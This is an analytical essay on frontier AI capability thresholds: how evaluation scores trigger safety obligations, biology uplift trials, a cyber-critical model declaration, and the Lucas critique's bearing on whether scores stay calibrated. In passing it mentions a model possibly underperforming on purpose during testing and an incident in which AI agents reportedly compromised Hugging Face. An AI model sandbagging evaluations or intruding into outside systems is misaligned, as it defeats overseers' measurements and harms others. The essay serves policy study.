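# Capability thresholds in AI policy: do test scores keep their meaning once they trigger obligations?

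## What capability thresholds are and what they trigger

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a company's own policy, or a law, requires something of the developer. The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build at great expense. They cover abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI.

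People in the field call the underlying promise an if-then commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions before going further. Part of the appeal is that people can agree on what would be alarming and what they would do about it without first settling how dangerous AI will become, a question on which experts disagree sharply. A company that thinks the alarming ability is decades away gives up very little by promising, unless the ability appears sooner.

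Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model meets the "if" condition. In an evaluation, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and a person or program grades the results to produce a score. The "then" part is the obligation that applies once a threshold is crossed, such as safeguards, tighter security, a report or a pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by the evaluation group METR, lists eight with conditions for halting development.

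### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) details the steps from identifying a concern to setting safeguards, and its biology threshold is a good example. The first step is a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and how an AI system would help them. The threat model for this threshold mainly concerns a novice, someone with basic technical training in a relevant field, who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

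The threshold is based on the threat model and is a written description rather than a number. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could have done without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or can complete the whole production cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

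OpenAI tests proxies because it can't test directly how much a model would help real attackers. Its evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include material from domain experts on topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. It runs the automated evaluations on every covered model before release. For some models it adds "deep dives", which can include experts trying to draw harmful help out of the model, or hands-on laboratory studies.

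The score from any of these depends heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a weapons test even if it knows the answers. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound, since outsiders may later find better techniques. Developers have to judge how much effort is enough, and they can fall short without meaning to. In an October 2024 note in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated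 its models was low.

For each automated evaluation, OpenAI sets a cut-off in advance. It calls this an "indicative threshold", a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework gives no figure for biology. The cut-off is a score on a test, whereas the capability threshold describes what a novice could do with the model's help. The score–risk relationship, meaning how much real-world risk a given score indicates, links the two. Calibration means estimating that relationship and setting the threshold, and with it the cut-off, accordingly. OpenAI is fairly open about relying on this link. One of its five conditions for tracking a danger is that evaluations can "measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm".

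When a model scores above the cut-off, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which weighs them together with other evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. The formal decision, in either direction, is called a declaration. But if the automated scores stay below their cut-offs, the group may conclude from those scores alone that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

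If OpenAI declares a model High in biology, it must have security controls to protect the model and robust safeguards against misuse before release. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who gets access. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

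The best-documented recent example of these steps concerns hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination (the model might have seen the answers in training), so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working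 attacks. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model, still rated Critical, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which the company's AI agents had compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did declare that its own flagship product had reached its most demanding level, which counts against the suspicion that no company will ever admit to crossing a threshold. But a perfect score and new attacks on hardened software are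 hard to dispute, so a model just under a cut-off would be a much better test of the incentives.

### What the main regimes attach to what

A regime is the set of rules and consequences under which developers produce scores. The six below mix two kinds of trigger. Company policies use the ability of the finished model, which takes an evaluation to establish. The laws mostly start from an input, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which a developer can work out before the model exists. (Whether computing power is a decent stand-in for danger is a dispute of its own.)

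| Regime | What triggers duties | What follows | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce experts in making novel ones; high-stakes misalignment; automated research | For weapons, at least the company's existing "ASL-3" protections; for the rest, mainly monitoring, reporting and security projects. Stricter measures are recommendations to the whole industry | Voluntary |
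| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: security controls and, for the two misuse categories, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, April 2026 | "Critical Capability Levels" in weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels in some areas | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and internal sign-off before outside release; a recommended security level | Voluntary |
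| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations create a presumption of systemic risk; the Code adds risk tiers that companies define by capability | Evaluation, risk mitigation, security, reports of serious incidents | Legal; signing the Code is optional |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Legal |
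| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models, on the Californian pattern | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Legal |

Companies define their thresholds for biological risk differently. A model meets Google DeepMind's if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has separate thresholds for existing and novel kinds of weapon. The first resembles OpenAI's. A model meets the second if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

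The companies also differ in how far a test score commits them to a response. OpenAI sets its cut-offs in advance. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", designed to be reached before a model gets to the dangerous level, and takes a closer look at any model that reaches one. If reviewers decide that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets the company reset a threshold that its own model has reached. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and relies on reasoned assessments in regular Risk Reports.

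The obligation that follows the declaration can also vary. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can already do.

Voluntary and legal duties overlap more than the last column of the table suggests. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. The law sets no capability threshold for biological weapons, but a threshold that a company sets for itself can thereby gain legal force. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May 2026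 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework aimed at the Californian law and the EU Code, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The companies' most demanding promises are therefore probably the hardest for regulators to enforce.

Scores also matter in California because SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. If attaching consequences to scores makes them less informative, laws of this type lose some of the evidence they exist to collect.

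### The question

The question is whether a score still indicates the same risk once it has consequences. Let R₀(s) be the average risk from models that score s when nothing depends on the score, and let R₁(s) be the average risk from models that score s when crossing a threshold triggers obligations. Calibration estimates R₀, but the policy relies on R₁ being the same function.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models scoring 60% on a laboratory-troubleshooting test double the share of novices who complete a key step. A developer sets its cut-off at 60%, and its next model scores 57%. If the testers worked as hard as they did before, that score is decent evidence that the new model helps novices slightly less. But the testers may have stopped refining their prompts a week early because 57% was conveniently below the cut-off, or someone may have removed training material that resembled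 the test without reducing the underlying skill. In either case, the model could more than double the share of novices who complete the step. This is gaming, which means changing a score without changing the risk it is meant to indicate.

The developer might also reduce the risk itself, as policymakers hoped, by putting strong safeguards around the model or not training the dangerous skill in the first place. With safeguards, a model that scores 62 can be much less dangerous than an unguarded model with the same score used to be. So R₁ can be higher or lower than R₀, and a gap between them isn't necessarily bad.

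Whether scores keep their meaning is a separate question from whether the thresholds are at the right level. Someone who argues that OpenAI's High threshold is far too lax, or that a cut-off of 60 should have been 40, takes the relationship between score and risk as known and is arguing about how much risk to accept. Scores can be informative even when the cut-off is badly placed, and a well-placed cut-off can become wrong if the relationship between score and risk changes. Moving the cut-off corrects a mistake about the level, but if developers have been adjusting to the old cut-off, they can adjust to the new one too.

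There is some reason to think the incentive is more than theoretical. Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, one of its justifications was that the old version had rewarded the company for not declaring higher thresholds crossed, because a declaration would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. That incentive concerns declarations more than scores, and its existence doesn't mean Anthropic acted on it. Earlier that month, Anthropic had declared that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks rather than rely on that judgement alone.

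## How a test score is made to stand for a real-world risk

Using a test score to predict the harm that a threshold is meant to limit requires four assumptions: that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the test tasks resemble real ones, that the people who might do harm need the help the model gives, and that the safeguards around the model stay the same. If any of these is wrong, even an accurate score can mislead.

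Some simple arithmetic shows how little of the risk a test measures. Suppose N people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a chance p₀ of succeeding with whatever else is available, and p₁ with free use of the model. Safeguards take away a share g of that advantage, and a successful attempt does damage D. The model then adds roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − g) × D

to the expected damage each year. A biology score bears on p₁, and only indirectly. Estimates of N and D rest on history, intelligence work and a good deal of guessing, and a helpful model might also raise N by tempting more people to try.

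### What has to hold

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that when the concern is misuse, developers may be able to show that their tests have drawn out enough of a model's capabilities. They can give testers more than an attacker would get, such as a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. The paper sees no comparable way to show this for models that might cause harm on their own, because testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and the model might be underperforming on purpose.

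The claim that test tasks resemble real ones is harder to defend. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test would also be unable to help someone cause the real harm. A model that is bad at laboratory troubleshooting might still be dangerous if it can steer someone towards a method that needs little troubleshooting.

People disagree about what attackers need. Many are reassured by the belief that attackers would need tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing experiments rather than reading about them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this term covers very different skills. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years to learn. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic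 skills. Their argument draws on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, not on a trial. If they are right, information is a larger part of what attackers lack, and a test of knowledge is a better proxy for real-world risk than it seems.

If safeguards remove 50% of the model's advantage instead of 90%, the added harm in the formula is five times as high, with no change in the test score. Few people know how much of the advantage safeguards actually remove. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for OpenAI, did not systematically assess whether users could get round the safeguards on some recent models, and said it was uncertain whether those safeguards would stop a highly motivated person.

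### Ruling risk out and ruling it in

A low score can rule out a risk only if elicitation was thorough and the harm requires the skill being tested. A high score doesn't depend on thorough elicitation, because the model has already done the task. But it establishes the risk only if the skill is more or less sufficient for the harm, meaning that someone with access to that skill could complete the remaining steps.

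A test can become less informative as models improve. Suppose 95% of models that could help a novice build a weapon pass a test, and 5% of harmless models do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 19, and a fail divides them by 19. A few years later, models have become much better at answering questions of every kind, so 99% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones pass. A fail still divides the odds by 10, but hardly any new models fail. A pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

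### What the biology evidence shows

Much of the argument about biological risk relies on the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025). It has 279 questions on practical laboratory problems, many of them with images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires the test-taker to pick out every true statement from a list. Expert virologists, with 15 to 30 minutes a question and any resource except AI or colleagues, get about 22% right. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own results, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from end to end.

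A model that can answer questions correctly may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Uplift trials address this by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternate between using AI and using only the internet. On the virology test, they got 5% right without AI and 28% with it, which was better than the experts' score. Across all eight sets of tasks, with 57 participants, the headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

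AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this replaced most of the help the models could have given. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If they are right about the paper, an attacker who already has it gains much less from a model than one who doesn't, even though the model's score is the same.

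Trials of whether AI helps people plan attacks on paper have had mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. For Anthropic's later trials, however, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold gain with the smaller Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to activate stronger safeguards in May 2025.

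Before 2025, almost no evidence came from real laboratories. The same list includes a wet-lab study by Anthropic with eight participants, which showed no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, where results tended to favour AI but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were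 growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus common in gene therapy. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

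Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from novices using mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Models that beat virologists on a test gave novices little help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

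*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, and attributes more of the failures to the models. It found that only 29 of the 77 participants had used a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked. The original coding had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people succeeded, the original count made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle. With the corrected count, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Choosing the fragments is purely computational, and the models had often given bad advice on it. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. A repeat of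 the trial could well find more uplift, although it is unknown how many of the people with the wrong fragments would have failed anyway.

The best available numbers for the remaining step, from laboratory success to an outbreak, are forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The median estimate was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. It rose to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, against 5% without. In the forecasters' judgement, then, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would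 roughly double the risk. Their first estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

In cyber offence, test tasks can be much closer to the harm itself. When Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into working attacks, it did much of what an attacker does, on real software. Less therefore depends on assuming that test tasks resemble real ones, though the damage still depends on who gets access and how fast defenders patch. For other kinds of work, including software development, education and political persuasion, Hong and colleagues note that randomised trials have often produced results that benchmarks gave no reason to expect. Automated AI research probably belongs in this group, because so much of the work takes a long time and is hard to grade.

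### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026 to explain why its thresholds had turned out less clear than it hoped. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive wet-lab trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous. It doesn't name the trial, but Active Site's is a likely candidate because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Anthropic co-founded, helped fund it.

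Part of the difficulty is time. According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before the end. The results appeared the following February, when they already described an earlier generation of models.

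Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests mean, while still using the quick tests to decide individual releases. This seems sensible for a model that a company can restrict later if a trial shows it is riskier than the quick tests suggested, but it would not help with one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already public.

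The evidence permits a company inside the zone to make either declaration. Anthropic says it took the cautious course and added the safeguards anyway. But inconclusive evidence leaves more room for incentives to influence the decision than a clear result would.

### A relationship that nobody has pinned down

There is no reasonable estimate of R₀, the relationship between score and risk before consequences applied, which would be needed to show that consequences changed what a score means. The biology trials provide something closer to a single imprecise data point. Participants in Active Site's trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so their 1.42-fold gain can't be matched to any particular score. A single point also can't show how fast risk rises with scores. The best available evidence for that is Anthropic's pair of figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but they concern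 only written plans.

Judging roughly from the width of the range around 1.42, a second trial of the same precision would have to find an uplift of about 3.5 for us to be confident that the two results differed. The uplift that a given score stands for could therefore double without such a comparison detecting the change.

The virology test and the larger trials date from 2025 or later, well after the first threshold policies of 2023, so they describe models whose makers already knew that scores could have consequences for them. GPT-4 came before the policies, but the trial that used it found an effect too small to use for calibration. Failing to detect a change in what scores mean is therefore weak evidence that their meaning has stayed the same.

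### Drift without any strategy

Scores can also lose or change their meaning when nobody is responding to a policy. A comparison of 2023 with 2026 would include all of the following changes, which are easy to mistake for an effect of thresholds.

Saturation is the most familiar way for a test score to lose its meaning. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the system's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the test. Each question adds most to B when its difficulty is close to what the best AI models can do, and little once they all get it right. B therefore falls as AI models improve, and halving it quadruples the variance from noise. Leaked questions also reduce B. In this model, one term covers both leaks and deliberate training for the test, so a fall in B would not reveal whether it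 was deliberate.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though some hard ones still separate models. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risk. Developers can write new tests, such as the exploratory one in OpenAI's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). But a new test needs its own calibration, which the 2025 trials don't provide.

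As tools improve, an old score comes to indicate more risk. A model's score is fixed on the day of the test, but the software around the model keeps improving and users learn how to get more out of it. Laboratory equipment is changing too. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment, and Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such systems can reduce the hands-on skill their users need. People still had to prepare the reagents and fix some of the equipment, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, so this is an early sign rather than a measured effect.

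The likely attackers may also change. Most of the trials study novices, but the users in five worrying biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were scientists, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). Scientists can spot wrong answers and already know how to handle cells, so the uplift measured in novices could understate theirs, because they make better use of the advice, or overstate it, because they need less of it.

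The risk a model is judged to add also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their control group free of AI, though few people outside a trial now use the internet without them. If the baseline is fixed, such as the tools available in 2021 that OpenAI uses, every improvement counts towards the threshold. If it is what an attacker could get elsewhere today, a model that only matches its rivals adds almost nothing, whatever its score.

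## The Lucas critique and its record in economics

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the idea that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the policy. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether such relationships hold. In the mid-1970s, governments relied heavily on large statistical models of the economy. Economists estimated from past data how spending, prices and wages moved together, then used the equations to predict the effects of a proposed policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that this method could provide no useful information about a new policy, even if the equations described the past perfectly.

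### The argument

Lucas wrote the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, such as the share of extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they tried out different policies. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Suppose policy follows a rule with parameters λ, for instance how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises. Then θ depends on λ, and the equation becomes

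y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A new rule therefore changes both how the government acts and how people respond to its actions. The standard method accounts only for the change in the government's actions.

A relationship estimated with θ held fixed is a reduced form, which describes how things moved together under particular rules. A structural relationship stays the same when the rules change, because it describes something they don't affect, such as people's tastes or what a machine can produce. The score–risk relationship R₀ is a reduced form because it depends on how hard testers tried and which safeguards companies chose. How much a fully elicited, unguarded model helps a novice grow cells is much closer to structural, because company policy doesn't change how hard cells are to grow.

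### Inflation and output

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had thought that governments could use it to choose between combinations of inflation and unemployment. In the 1970s the pattern seemed to vanish. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that US inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached about 9% soon afterwards.

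Lucas's version concerns output, which usually rises when unemployment falls. Imagine sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of its own product at once but learns about prices elsewhere only later. If its own price rises, demand for its product may have gone up, in which case it should produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case it has gained nothing. A sensible seller assumes that it is a bit of both. Averaged over all markets, this gives

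output = normal output + β × τ² / (σ² + τ²) × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β is how strongly sellers respond to what they think is a real gain, τ² is the variance of price movements specific to one market, and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level.

Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so the multiplier is 0.5. Inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. In a year when it happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist studying these years would find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a per cent more output, and might advise the government to hold inflation at 6% to raise output by 2%. But once sellers expect 6%, the whole line shifts, and 6% inflation goes with normal output, as 2% did before.

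The slope can change as well. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic and σ² triples, the multiplier falls to 0.25, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually reflects inflation. Test scores could change in either way. If the line shifts, every score indicates more risk than it used to, or less. If it flattens, the same gap between two models' scores indicates a smaller difference in risk. The sellers in Lucas's example are only trying not to be fooled by inflation, and nobody cheats or tries to mislead the central bank.

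Relationships can also become stronger when policy changes. Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated any credit as permanent, but governments often want a temporary one to encourage companies to buy sooner. In Lucas's most extreme case, a short-lived credit had about seven times the effect of a permanent one. If the credit was off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He thought more realistic delays would reduce these figures, but still expected the true effect to be several times the standard estimate.

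Lucas argued that the models' success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. He thought they forecast well because θ usually drifts slowly and forecasters kept re-estimating it. The same reasoning applies to an AI benchmark that predicted other measures of ability well for years while nothing depended on its scores. That record isn't much of a guide to how well the benchmark will predict those measures once its scores trigger obligations.

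### Two related laws

People often group the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, and sometimes treat all three as the same idea. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority relies on it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where a seemingly dependable link between interest rates and the money supply had broken down. The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

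Goodhart's law doesn't specify why a regularity fails when an authority uses it. Banks might find a way round a control, or the link might never have been causal. In the second case, acting on the link would fail even if nobody responded, just as warming a thermometer doesn't warm the room.

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure the people being measured will face to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Test scores in schools were one of his examples. Of the three ideas, his comes closest to requiring deliberate manipulation, although a teacher who drills pupils on likely questions may honestly believe the drilling helps them.

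An auditor who finds that an AI company ran its tests honestly has largely ruled out Campbell's problem. But if the company changed its training or safeguards in response to the threshold, even openly and for good reasons, the old calibration is still wrong.

### Looking for the breaks

The economists whose models Lucas attacked mostly accepted his logic but doubted that it mattered much in practice. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues describe these economists' early tests. Alan Blinder found no breaks between 1955 and 1987 in equations that predicted inflation from its own past. Gordon and King found that the rule for US money growth changed in 1967 but the inflation equation did not.

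A more dramatic policy change came in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began a severe campaign against inflation. Olivier Blanchard found that the Phillips curve in a leading commercial model barely moved, at least until 1982, whereas the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted markedly. The difference may reflect how easily people can adjust. Bond traders can change their prices in minutes and lose money if they don't, while many wages are fixed for a year or more. Bennett McCallum suggested another reason the Phillips curve stayed stable, that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve would persist.

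The breakdown of the 1970s may not have been an example of the critique. Otto Eckstein simulated seven possible causes, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and only the jump in oil prices produced both high inflation and high unemployment. A break in prices or test scores that coincides with a new policy is therefore not enough to show that the policy caused it.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested it on British demand for money by checking whether the relationship stayed stable when the process behind its inputs changed. It did, and they cite numerous other studies with similar results. But the survey also showed that few of the economists who cited Lucas had tested his claim, so the lack of evidence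 partly reflects a lack of testing.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, an early version of an article published in 2003, compared models more directly using US data from 1966 to 1997. One model predicted inflation and output purely from past values, which is what Lucas had warned against. The others assumed that people look ahead and optimise, which was supposed to make the models immune to his critique. When Estrella and Fuhrer tested for breaks at known dates, such as Volcker's change of policy, they could not reject stability for the backward-looking model but could reject it for the forward-looking ones, in one case overwhelmingly. Deriving a model from a theory of people's choices evidently does not make it structural if the theory is wrong.

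But Estrella and Fuhrer also ran a test that estimated the date of the break from the data, and every model failed it. For the backward-looking model, the most likely break was in 1983, and a change that large would appear about 2% of the time even if nothing had really changed. They also warned that a model that stayed stable through past policy changes may not stay stable through a bigger one.

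### Why the effects are hard to find

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (working paper 2002, published 2005), Rudebusch asked what economists should expect to see if Lucas is right. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, so the critique holds by design. Halfway through each simulation, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as estimates suggest the Federal Reserve had changed its own. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied the standard test for a break, which has a 5% false-alarm rate.

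The median detection rate across his combinations of models and rules was 6%, and the highest was 15.8%, even though the test used 30 years of data on each side of the break and the date of the break was known. So the failure to find breaks in real data is weak evidence against the critique.

Rudebusch concluded instead that the effects were small. The coefficients of the fitted model changed only modestly when the policy did, so an economist who ignored the critique would have made only small errors. He says this can happen because the policy change is small or because people's behaviour depends only weakly on policy. In his simulations, the strength of that dependence was determined largely by how sensitive spending was to interest rates. In a simple version of the model with very forward-looking people, doubling that sensitivity increased the variation in one coefficient from 0.28 to 0.42.

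In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006; journal version 2010), Lubik and Surico replied that the standard test wrongly assumes that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the break. Better monetary policy makes the economy more stable, which shrinks those errors and hides the change in the coefficients. In 20,000 simulations of the Volcker policy change, the errors in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half.

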